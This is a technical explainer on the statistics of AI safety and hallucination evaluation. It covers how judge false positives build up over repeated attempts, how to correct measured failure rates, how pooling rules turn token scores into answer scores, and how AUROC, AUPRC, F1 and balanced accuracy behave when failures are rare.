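Allowing an attack more attempts gives the model more chances to fail and the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent, false positives accumulate by the same formula as failures. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a false positive rate of 1%, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 39.5% of requests after 50 responses to each. In practice, false positives probably cluster, because a judge that misclassifies one response is likely to misclassify similar ones, so the increase should usually be smaller.

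Scoring each request by its worst response can also turn a negligible difference between two models into a large one, because it multiplies the judge's false alarms. Suppose that neither model ever fails, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's responses and 0.5% of the other's. With one response per request, the models look almost identical. With 50, they appear to fail on about 5% and 22% of requests. When the published score uses the worst of many responses, checking the judge on single responses is therefore not enough, and the evaluator would need to check the responses that the judge picks out.

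*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the success rates of five attack methods for the judge's false alarms, by multiplying each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. One method, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. On Gemma 3 1B, it had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction can't add failures that the judge missed, because people labelled only flagged responses. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, since it is then more likely that at least one of them is a real failure.

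### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, the formula for the measured rate can be turned round to recover the true one:

true failure rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) developed this correction for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating the judge's error rates from a set of labelled responses.

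For U, whose measured rate was 3.435% before rounding, the correction gives (3.435 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 0.5%. For V it gives (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 1%, so U is again the safer model.

This correction works only if the evaluator uses each model's own error rates. Labelling is expensive, so an evaluator might measure the judge's errors on one model and use them for both. With V's error rates, U's corrected rate is 2.7%, and U looks even worse compared with V than it did before the correction. Shared error rates can never fix a reversed order, because the correction then divides the measured gap between any two models by the same positive number, which makes the gap larger without changing its direction.

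In the biology test, Fiedler found that Gemma 3 gave wrong answers 12.7 percentage points more often than Qwen, according to the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on Qwen widened the gap to 33 points, even though Gemma 3 actually gave wrong answers 4.8 points less often than Qwen.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and the false positive rate are close, because it divides by the difference between them. A small difference magnifies any error in the estimates. If the two rates are equal, the divisor is zero and the measured rate contains no information about the true one, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge beats random guessing. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large's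 sensitivity was only about nine points higher than its false positive rate. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the 95% interval for the difference between the two models ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's.

Rare failures cause a related problem even with a good judge, because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If an evaluator estimated the judge's false positive rate on U at 2% instead of 3%, U's corrected rate would be 1.6%, higher than V's. At 3.5%, it would be slightly below zero. Even if the error rates were known exactly, chance would make the corrected rate negative in about one in five tests with 1,000 responses, because the judge would flag fewer than 3% of U's responses. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for estimating how common a disease is, warns of this problem whenever the measured rate is below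 the false positive rate or above the sensitivity.

A measured failure rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI agents that handle transactions for users. Its judge reported no failures in one batch, although it detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If an evaluator knew from such data that a judge caught 20% of failures, no flags in 1,000 turns would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But the paper measured the judge's sensitivity per pattern of failure and the failure rate per turn, so, as it acknowledges, a correction that combines the two is only a rough illustration.

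Evaluators can instead use a method called PPI++, in which people label a random sample of each model's responses and the judge is used only to refine the result. The evaluator starts from the failure rate that people found in the sample, then adjusts it if the judge's rate on the remaining responses differs from its rate on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the methods compared, but it requires new labels for every model.

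When failures are rare, people can instead review every response that the judge flags. For U and V, that would mean about 53 responses out of 2,000. Discarding the false alarms would leave rates of 0.45% and 0.9%, which are slightly too low but in the right order. The order would still be wrong if the judge caught 90% of U's failures but fewer than 45% of V's. Reviewers could discover this only by also labelling some of the responses that the judge passed.

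## How do scores on single tokens become a verdict on an answer?

The judges described so far read a whole response and decide whether it is a failure. Many detectors instead give every token a suspicion score, then use a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the answer. The pooling rule affects which detector looks best and, when evaluators use a detector to compare models, which model looks safest.

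Some detectors compute their token scores from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. If the chosen token had probability p, its suspicion score can be −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and rises as p falls. A detector can also use entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many candidates. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives the usual formulas, which take the average or the maximum of these scores over a sentence.

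Other detectors apply a classifier to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Researchers train the classifier on labelled examples to estimate how likely each token is to be part of a hallucination.

### Four pooling rules

Suppose a detector scores two answers of 20 tokens each. In the first, one token scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, as might happen when a model invents a date in an otherwise safe sentence. In the second, every token scores 0.2.

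| Pooling rule | One token at 0.9, the rest at 0.05 | Every token at 0.2 | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.20 | Second |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.20 | First |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 0.48 | 0.20 | First |
| Sum | 1.85 | 4.00 | Second |

The mean and the sum always rank answers of equal length the same way, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens. They can disagree when lengths differ. An answer with 50 tokens that each score 0.05 contains nothing suspicious, but its sum is 2.5, higher than that of the answer with the invented date.

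Some rule changes alter the scores without changing how the answers rank. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's confidence, is the exponential of the mean of −log p. It ranks answers exactly as the mean does, because a larger number always has a larger exponential.

### Longer answers

Averaging token scores hides a single error in a long answer. If one token scores 0.9 and the others 0.05, the mean is 0.05 + 0.85 ÷ n for an answer of n tokens. The mean falls from 0.09 at 20 tokens to 0.054 at 200. Beyond 85 tokens, the answer looks less suspicious than one in which every token scores a harmless 0.06.

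The maximum has the opposite problem, because false alarms build up over tokens as a judge's do over repeated attempts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens. If the alarms are independent, the any-error formula gives false alarms on about 10% of clean 100-token answers and 63% of clean 1,000-token answers. A model that writes ten times as much would look far worse even if it never made a mistake. The detector would need a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token to get back to 10% on the longer answers, and the stricter threshold would miss more real errors. False alarms will rise less with length if they cluster, for instance around a repeated unusual name.

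Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, measured this effect on answers to short factual questions, with each detector set to catch 80% of wrong answers. Scoring each answer by its lowest-confidence word wrongly flagged 25% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 77% in the longest. Averaging confidence over the whole answer gave similar but high false alarm rates of 57% and 54%.

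A sum of −log p ranks answers by the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the token probabilities. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that each further token multiplies this product by a number below 1, so longer answers look more uncertain.

The simplest correction is to divide a score by the answer's length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) instead estimates how scores change with length across many answers and removes that trend. For tasks such as summarization, where length may affect quality, it uses quality labels to avoid removing the part of the trend that reflects quality.

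Correcting for length makes little difference when all the answers are short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares raw and length-normalized probabilities on five sets of short answers to questions about images. Its performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one (guessing gives 50%). Normalizing changed the AUROC by at most one percentage point.

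### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao and colleagues designed Lowest Span Confidence (LSC) as a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It joins tokens into words and averages the token probabilities within each word. It then averages each pair of neighbouring words and uses the lowest result as the answer's score. A rare but correct name lowers the score less when the words next to it have high probabilities, but an invented phrase of two or more words still produces a low score.

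They compared LSC with other rules on four sets of short-answer questions, using four small open models, and on RAGTruth, a collection of 899 longer responses in which people marked the hallucinations. Within each column below, all the rules combine the same token probabilities. The short-answer figures are averages, two of them calculated from separately published results.

| What decides the answer's score | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, RAGTruth |
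|---|---|---|
| Least confident word | 80.7% (1st) | 37.5% (6th) |
| Least confident word pair, geometric mean | 80.1% (2nd) | 38.3% (5th) |
| Least confident word pair, arithmetic mean (LSC) | 79.9% (3rd) | 58.7% (2nd) |
| Least confident token | 75.2% (4th) | 42.8% (4th) |
| Least confident sentence | 68.7% (5th) | 67.1% (1st) |
| Average over the whole answer | 62.1% (6th) | 47.3% (3rd) |

Twelve of the 15 pairs of rules change order between the two columns. One step of LSC averages two neighbouring words. Using a geometric mean (the square root of the product) there instead of an arithmetic mean lowers LSC by 20.4 points on RAGTruth, the most surprising drop. LSC then falls from second place to fifth, behind both the whole-answer average and the least confident token. On short answers, the same change raises LSC by 0.2 points.

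An isolated dip in confidence lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If two neighbouring words have confidences of 0.01 and 0.9, their arithmetic mean is 0.46 and their geometric mean is 0.09. If both words have a confidence of 0.2, both means are 0.2. The second pair therefore scores as less confident than the first under the arithmetic mean, but more confident under the geometric mean. A long answer is likely to contain at least one correct word to which the model gave very low confidence, and under the geometric mean that word can determine the whole score.

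On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses, the same replacement lowered the score by only one to three points, so a 20-point loss isn't typical of longer text. The RAGTruth figure also mixes three kinds of task, which exaggerates the differences between rules. Qiao and colleagues don't break down the geometric version's results by task, but they do so for the rule that uses the least confident word, which scored almost the same overall.

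| RAGTruth task | Least confident word | LSC | Least confident sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 43.7% | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| Summarizing | 48.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% |
| Describing data | 44.2% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| All three together | 37.5% | 58.7% | 67.1% |

Scoring an answer by its least confident word works worse overall than on any single task, while scoring it by its least confident sentence works better overall than on any single task. This is possible because the overall figure also compares responses from different tasks. A rule's overall figure rises if it gives higher suspicion scores to responses from a task where hallucinations are common. On summaries alone, the three rules are within six points of each other, and all are close to guessing.

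Qiao and colleagues also compared pairs of responses to the same task, scored by the same model and similar in length. LSC gave the hallucinated response the higher suspicion score 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging the two least confident words in the response, adjacent or not, did so 43% of the time. LSC's lead over that rule was nine points in this fairer comparison, down from 15 on RAGTruth as a whole.

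No pooling rule can detect an error that did not affect the token scores. One RAGTruth response stated that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, and the model's confidence dropped at "opposed Indian". LSC ranked this response as more suspicious than 99.9% of comparable ones, while the whole-answer average ranked it as less suspicious than most. Another response gave invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs, and both rules ranked it among the least suspicious 1%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable responses, LSC caught 9.4% of the hallucinated responses in which the model was confident overall, about as many as random flagging would catch.

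### Labels that also depend on length

The short-answer results have a further weakness. Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, either in wording or in a numerical representation of meaning. Santilli and colleagues found that such labels often depend on length, since a correct but wordy answer overlaps less with a short reference. If a detector also rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong, it will match the labels because of length, whether or not the answers are true.

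One study tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, changing only the method for labelling answers. The detectors' ranking changed with the labelling method. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from similarity to a reference, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with people, who labelled 450 of the answers.

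Santilli and colleagues prove that random labelling errors, unrelated to a detector's scores, do not systematically favour any detector. At worst they pull every AUROC towards 50%. Errors that depend on an answer's length can raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's, and collecting more answers with the same labels won't remove this bias.

This bias may explain part of the disagreement between short answers and RAGTruth. Among correct short answers, the suspicion score from the least confident word rose with length (a correlation of 0.43), while the whole-answer average hardly depended on it (−0.08). Labels that penalize long answers would therefore favour the least-confident-word rule. People labelled the RAGTruth answers. Qiao and colleagues also ran one of their detectors' models on SimpleQA, with another language model as the judge. The least confident token scored 61.5% and LSC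 51.8%, although LSC was nearly five points ahead on the four main sets. One model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that LSC's lead on short answers depends on how evaluators label them.

### Pooling inside a trained detector

Pooling seems to matter less when researchers train the rest of the detector around it. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained a classifier that computes many features of each token's activations. It keeps the highest value of each feature across tokens and combines these values into one score. Evidence from several tokens can therefore add up, unlike in a detector that takes the maximum of finished token scores. On short answers, this method beat averaging in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about two points on average.

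They also show why averaging could slow learning. If only s of an answer's T tokens carry any signal, averaging weakens the gradient, which is used to adjust the classifier during training. Under simplifying assumptions, using the maximum token score instead of the average increases the gradient's squared size by a factor that grows as (T ÷ s)².

*HALT* (2026) found the opposite order for a detector that reads the sequence of token probabilities. Averaging beat the maximum by 0.6 points on a score that weights faulty and acceptable answers equally, and pooling only the top 15% of positions beat both by about two points. Differences this small would change the order only of detectors that were already close. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes reading only the last token of each reasoning step instead of pooling, since that token's activations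 can contain information from everything before it.

### RAGognizer

Detectors can also rank differently when researchers score them on whole answers instead of tokens. In *RAGOGNIZER*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) attached a small classifier to the middle layer of a language model and trained the two together, using labels on individual tokens. To compare this detector with others on whole answers, they used its highest token score as the score for the answer. The table gives the AUROC on tokens and on answers for the six detectors they tested both ways.

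| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 95.6 / 91.9 | 61.0 / 65.8 | 69.0 / 60.9 |
| HDM-2 | 90.6 / 88.0 | 68.7 / 75.4 | 75.0 / 69.6 |
| RAGognizer | 90.3 / 87.4 | 93.3 / 94.9 | 77.0 / 72.7 |
| Lookback Lens | 85.4 / 87.5 | 77.8 / 94.4 | not tested |
| HallucinationProbes | 70.1 / 78.1 | 70.0 / 83.3 | 76.4 / 76.3 |
| HaloScope | 55.9 / 53.5 | 48.4 / 71.4 | not tested |

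On HDM-Bench, RAGognizer leads HallucinationProbes by 0.7 points on tokens but trails by 3.6 on answers. Such reversals occur in only three of the table's 36 pairs, and in one of them the lead on answers is just 0.1 points. More often, the order stays the same but the size of the gap changes. On RAGognize, for example, Lookback Lens trails RAGognizer by 15.5 points on tokens but by less than one point on answers.

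The pooling rule may not be the cause of these changes, because token-level and answer-level scores also weight errors differently. An invented 50-token passage counts 50 times as much as an invented one-token date in a token-level score, but each counts as one faulty answer in an answer-level score. Ridder and colleagues state the pooling rule for RAGognizer but not for the methods they compare it with, and they don't report how averaging would have changed the results.

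The choice of dataset changes the order much more. On whole answers, LettuceDetect ranks first of the six on RAGTruth, which it was trained on, and last on RAGognize. RAGognizer has the best average over four datasets, 86.4% against 83.1% for HallucinationProbes, but one of the four is RAGognize, which Ridder and colleagues built and used to train RAGognizer. Without RAGognize, RAGognizer's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.4.

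### TokenHD

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results token by token, without pooling the scores. Its TokenHD detectors mark errors in solutions to mathematics problems, and the paper compares these marks with labels from GPT-5 and o3. The main score, F1, combines precision and sensitivity and covers only solutions that contain errors. For correct solutions, the paper reports the share of tokens that the detector leaves unmarked.

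The two detectors rank differently on the two scores. On a set of 500 problems, the smallest TokenHD detector had an F1 of 63.6% on faulty solutions, against 55.1% for QwQ-32B, a model about 50 times its size. But it left only 94.8% of the tokens in correct solutions unmarked, against 99.8% for QwQ-32B. On the other three mathematics benchmarks, TokenHD was also ahead on faulty solutions and behind on correct ones.

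This weakness could become serious if one marked token were enough to reject a solution. TokenHD wrongly marks 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions. If wrong marks fell at random, TokenHD would reject more than 99% of correct 100-token solutions, and QwQ-32B would reject about 20%. If the marks were concentrated in a few solutions, TokenHD might reject as few as 5%. Min and colleagues also report AUROC, between 87% and 90% for their largest detector, but again only for tokens in faulty solutions. A developer screening whole solutions would need to know how many correct ones receive a mark.

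They did pool token scores in one experiment, to choose among ten new solutions to problems that a model had first got wrong. Choosing the solution with the lowest average suspicion gave a correct answer 31.8% of the time. Averaging only the most suspicious 10% of tokens raised this to 34.3%. The best rule, at 35.2%, used only the score of each solution's least suspicious token. In the 20-token example above, that rule would choose the answer with the token at 0.9, because its other tokens score 0.05. Perhaps the detector raises the scores of all the tokens in a solution it rates as suspicious, so even the lowest score carries information about the whole solution.

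### AggTruth

Some detectors pool information before they score a token. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses attention, which measures how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. A model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each spread their attention differently. For every new token, AggTruth reduces each head's attention over a source passage to one number, and a classifier uses these numbers to look for hallucinations.

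Matys and colleagues compared four ways to calculate that number:

- the total attention on the passage
- how similar the head's attention is to that of other heads in the same layer
- how widely the head spreads its attention (its entropy)
- how far the head's attention is from the layer's average.

They tested four models, training the classifier on either question answering or summarization and testing it on both. They measured how far each rule fell short of the best AUROC that any method reached on the same test. Distance from the layer's average came closest in five of the eight combinations, entropy in two and the total in one. Matys and colleagues recommend the total as a default, partly because they found it had the smallest overall shortfall. But averaging their best published results for each rule gives a shortfall of 4.2% for the total and 4.1% for distance from the layer's average,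 effectively a tie. The total is still the fastest to compute and easiest to explain.

AggTruth then pools again, over overlapping windows of eight tokens. A window counts as hallucinated if any of its tokens is, so one hallucinated token in the middle of an answer produces eight hallucinated windows. But the classifier receives the average of each feature over the window, in which that token has a weight of only one eighth.

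## Which detector looks best when failures are rare?

Detectors usually have to find a few failures among many acceptable outputs. Some of the scores evaluators use to rank them depend on how rare the failures are and on which class counts as positive. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether a detector can tell if a document supports a claim. Supported claims are labeled 1 and form the positive class, while unsupported claims, or hallucinations, are labeled 0 and are usually rarer. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) divided a later version of the benchmark into 14 datasets, and in nine of them fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported.

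Suppose that 95% of the claims in a dataset are supported, and that a program calls every claim supported. It is right 95% of the time, although it never catches a hallucination. It does even better on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

When supported claims are the positive class, the program has a precision of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 1, so its F1 is 0.97. Its F1 falls to 0 when hallucinations are the positive class, because it then has no true positives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 either way, because it gets every supported claim right and every hallucination wrong.

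Two other measures, AUROC and AUPRC, use a detector's scores instead of its verdicts. AUROC is the chance that a random failure gets a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable output. To calculate AUPRC, an evaluator gradually lowers the threshold for flagging an output and averages the precision over all levels of sensitivity. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but its AUPRC is about equal to the share of failures in the data.

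| Measure | Always "supported", supported claims positive | Always "supported", hallucinations positive | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0 | yes |
| AUPRC | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |

The last column assumes that the detector itself stays the same and only the mix of outputs changes.

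A program that never flags anything can beat a useful detector on some of these measures. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on 16,311 claims from RAGTruth, about 8% of which were hallucinated. The detector caught 984 hallucinations, missed 282 and raised 1,396 false alarms.

| Measure | HalluGuard | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
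| F1, supported claims positive | 94% | 96% |
| F1, hallucinations positive | 54% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 50% |

Bergeron and colleagues avoid this problem because they treat hallucinations as the positive class and report balanced accuracy. But a reader who saw only the detector's F1 of 94% could not tell that using no detector would give a higher F1.

### Two judges at 8.3% prevalence

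Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compare two judges on the same golden set. The one they call judge A gave the 1,000 verdicts that appear near the start.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 | A |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 | B |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% | A |
| False positive rate | 14.5% | 7.5% | B |
| Precision | 32% | 41% | B |
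| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | B |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | A |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want a judge for comparing models. Even a judge with the same error rates on two models shrinks the measured gap between their failure rates. The share of the gap that remains is the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

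They add that a score for judges should not depend on the golden set's prevalence or on which class is called positive. F1 depends on both. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, still depends on prevalence but not on which class is called positive. Judge B also scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68).

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models drawn at random. The judge that put the most pairs of models in the right order counted as the best. They then checked how often each measure, calculated on a separate golden set, would have picked that judge.

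| Measure | Picks the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The simulated judges were much worse than most judges anyone would consider using. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate independently from anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were more likely to flag an acceptable output than a failure. Part of balanced accuracy's advantage probably comes from rejecting these judges. The paper also gives conflicting sample sizes for the same results, with 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800 in the main text, but 2,000 for both in the appendix.

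The models' failure rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and only about one model in 12 failed less than 5% of the time. Collot and colleagues also tested golden sets in which as few as 0.5% of the outputs were failures, and balanced accuracy still lost the least. Those tests changed the data used to pick the judge but not how often the models failed.

### When the models themselves rarely fail

A judge that preserves more of the gap between two models may also add more noise. Suppose an evaluator collects n responses from each of two models with similar failure rates, and the judge flags a share m of them. The measured gap then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(2m(1 − m) ÷ n). Dividing the preserved gap by this noise gives

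J × true gap ÷ √(2m(1 − m) ÷ n)

The higher this ratio, the more likely the judge is to rank the models correctly. Collot and colleagues don't calculate it, but they give the figures needed to do so for judges A and B. The last column below shows how many responses judge A needs to rank two models as reliably as judge B does with 100.

| True failure rate | Precision of A | Precision of B | Responses A needs to match 100 with B |
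|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 76% | 82 |
| 8.3% | 32% | 41% | 98 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 114 |

The two judges perform almost equally well at the failure rate in the paper. Judge B is better when fewer than about 7% of responses are failures, and judge A is better when failures are common, but the difference is small. If two models fail on 0.5% and 1.5% of requests and an evaluator has 10,000 responses from each, judge A would rank them in the wrong order about 11% of the time and judge B about 10%.

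The second example in the paper is less favourable to balanced accuracy. One judge catches 25% of failures and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable outputs. The other catches 20% and never raises a false alarm. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. But even when 20% of outputs are failures, as in their golden set, the first judge would need about a third more responses than the second to rank two models equally well. At 1% prevalence, it would need about ten times as many. Nearly all of its flags would then be false alarms, and random variation in their number would hide the small difference in real failures between the models.

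At any given prevalence, this ratio ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation coefficient, an older measure of the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the true labels. An evaluator could therefore estimate each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on the golden set, recalculate the coefficient for the failure rate expected in the models, and choose the judge with the highest value.

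That would not protect against a judge whose error rates differ between models. Collot and colleagues list their assumption of equal error rates among their limitations. As the number of responses grows, sampling noise matters less, and unequal error rates become the main danger.

### The dispute over AUPRC

AUROC and AUPRC summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds, so an evaluator can compare detectors before choosing a threshold. Researchers often claim that AUPRC is better when one class is rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the best-known argument against relying on AUROC.

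In one simulation, a detector caught half of 1,000 failures and wrongly flagged 16% of acceptable outputs. With 1,000 acceptable outputs, it raised 160 false alarms and its precision was about 76%. With 10,000, it raised 1,600 false alarms and its precision fell to about 24%. Its AUROC was 0.8 in both cases, so that score does not reflect that most of the flags were wrong in the second case. A second simulated detector ranked more of the failures at the very top. Its AUROC was also 0.8, but its AUPRC was higher.

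Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared five programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce small molecules that regulate other genes. On a test set where 0.8% of the candidates were real, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), while MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro). The other three programs ranked in the same order on both measures.

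McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They show that the two measures are closely related. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the score of each failure in turn, then

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − share of acceptable outputs × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of outputs flagged)

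The two measures differ because AUPRC divides by the share of outputs flagged. This share is small at a high threshold, so false alarms there lower AUPRC much more. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a failure with the acceptable output ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. They conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the failures are.

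Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the choice. Detector R scores a fifth of the failures above every acceptable output and the rest just below the top 30% of acceptable outputs. Detector S scores every failure just below the top 10% of acceptable outputs.

| Measure | R | S | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, any prevalence | 0.76 | 0.90 | S |
| AUPRC at 50% prevalence | 0.71 | 0.76 | S |
| AUPRC at 10% prevalence | 0.34 | 0.33 | R, barely |
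| AUPRC at 1% prevalence | 0.22 | 0.05 | R |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures. A team with time to read only the 20 most suspicious outputs would find 20 failures with R and none with S. A team that must catch 90 failures would read 2,970 acceptable outputs with R, but only 990 with S. Failures are equally rare for both teams, but AUPRC suits the first and AUROC suits the second.

McDermott and colleagues are therefore right that rarity alone doesn't settle the choice. But as failures become rarer, the detector with the higher AUPRC changes from S to R. When almost every output is acceptable, precision is close to zero except at thresholds with hardly any false alarms, so AUPRC depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking. In a comparison of methods that predict missing connections in networks, *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) similarly found that AUROC and AUPRC often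 disagreed substantially when negatives outnumbered positives by ten to one.

Choosing detectors by AUPRC can also favour groups in which failures are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two equally large groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly kept whichever change to the scores most improved AUPRC. The scores improved much more for the 5% group, and in the more realistic of two versions they got worse for the 1% group. On real data about people, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but better matched the prediction that AUPRC favours the higher-prevalence group where the prevalences differed more. Choosing a detector of harmful replies by AUPRC could likewise favour catching common failures, such as insults, over rare ones, such as weapons advice.

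McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The claim is still in use. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative when the classes are highly imbalanced.

Part of the dispute comes from treating a curve and the area under it as the same thing. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly recommend the precision-recall *plot*, which shows what share of flags will be wrong at each level of sensitivity. McDermott and colleagues accept that such plots are useful but object to picking a detector by the area, which may average over thresholds that nobody intends to use.

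### Comparing scores across models

A detector's AUPRC scores are also hard to compare across models, because the models fail at different rates. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images from inside the digestive tract. Between 44.1% and 76.5% of the answers contained an error, depending on the model. The table shows AUROC, then AUPRC, for four of the detectors on the models with the highest and lowest error rates.

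| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with an error | 76.5% | 44.1% |
| RadFlag | 37.0 / 73.1 | 45.3 / 39.3 |
| Highest token entropy | 59.5 / 86.0 | 74.7 / 62.0 |
| Average token entropy | 51.9 / 76.4 | 74.6 / 74.8 |
| ReXTrust | 93.0 / 97.2 | 91.4 / 88.9 |

RadFlag does worse than random guessing on MedGemma, with an AUROC of 37.0, but its AUPRC there is 73.1. The highest token entropy is clearly informative on Lingshu, yet its AUPRC there is only 62.0. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 76.5 on MedGemma and 44.1 on Lingshu. Lawal and colleagues therefore use AUROC as their main measure and note that AUPRC is directly comparable only between detectors tested on the same model.

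The prevalences also depend on a severity threshold. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against an expert reference, and Lawal and colleagues counted anything below a perfect 1 as a hallucination. A more lenient threshold would have lowered every model's prevalence, and therefore the AUPRC that a detector could reach by guessing.

The two entropy detectors differ only in their pooling rule. On Lingshu they tie on AUROC, but averaging scores almost 13 points higher on AUPRC. Hallucinations aren't rare there, so imbalance can't explain the gap. Averaging must do better at the top of the ranking and worse further down, which is the kind of difference McDermott and colleagues describe.

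Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, measured how random predictions score as the share of positives rises from 1% to 99%. AUPRC rose roughly in line with that share, so guessing would score about 0.90 on a common image benchmark where 90% of the test items count as anomalies. F1 also rose, to about 0.70. AUROC and the Matthews coefficient (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) stayed near 0.5 on average.

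AUROC varied most between runs, however. At the extremes, the runs that scored above 0.5 averaged about 0.75, so a random detector could easily have scored that high. A single item in the rarer class would produce this much variation, because its rank would be pure luck. A measure can therefore be independent of prevalence and still be very unreliable when there are few failures to test on.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of 18 models to catch mistakes in how the models use software tools. To try to make AUPRC comparable across models, they divided it by each model's share of failures, so a score of 1 means no better than guessing. But the highest possible score also depends on that share. A perfect detector would score 5 on a model that fails 20% of the time and 20 on a model that fails 5%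 of the time.

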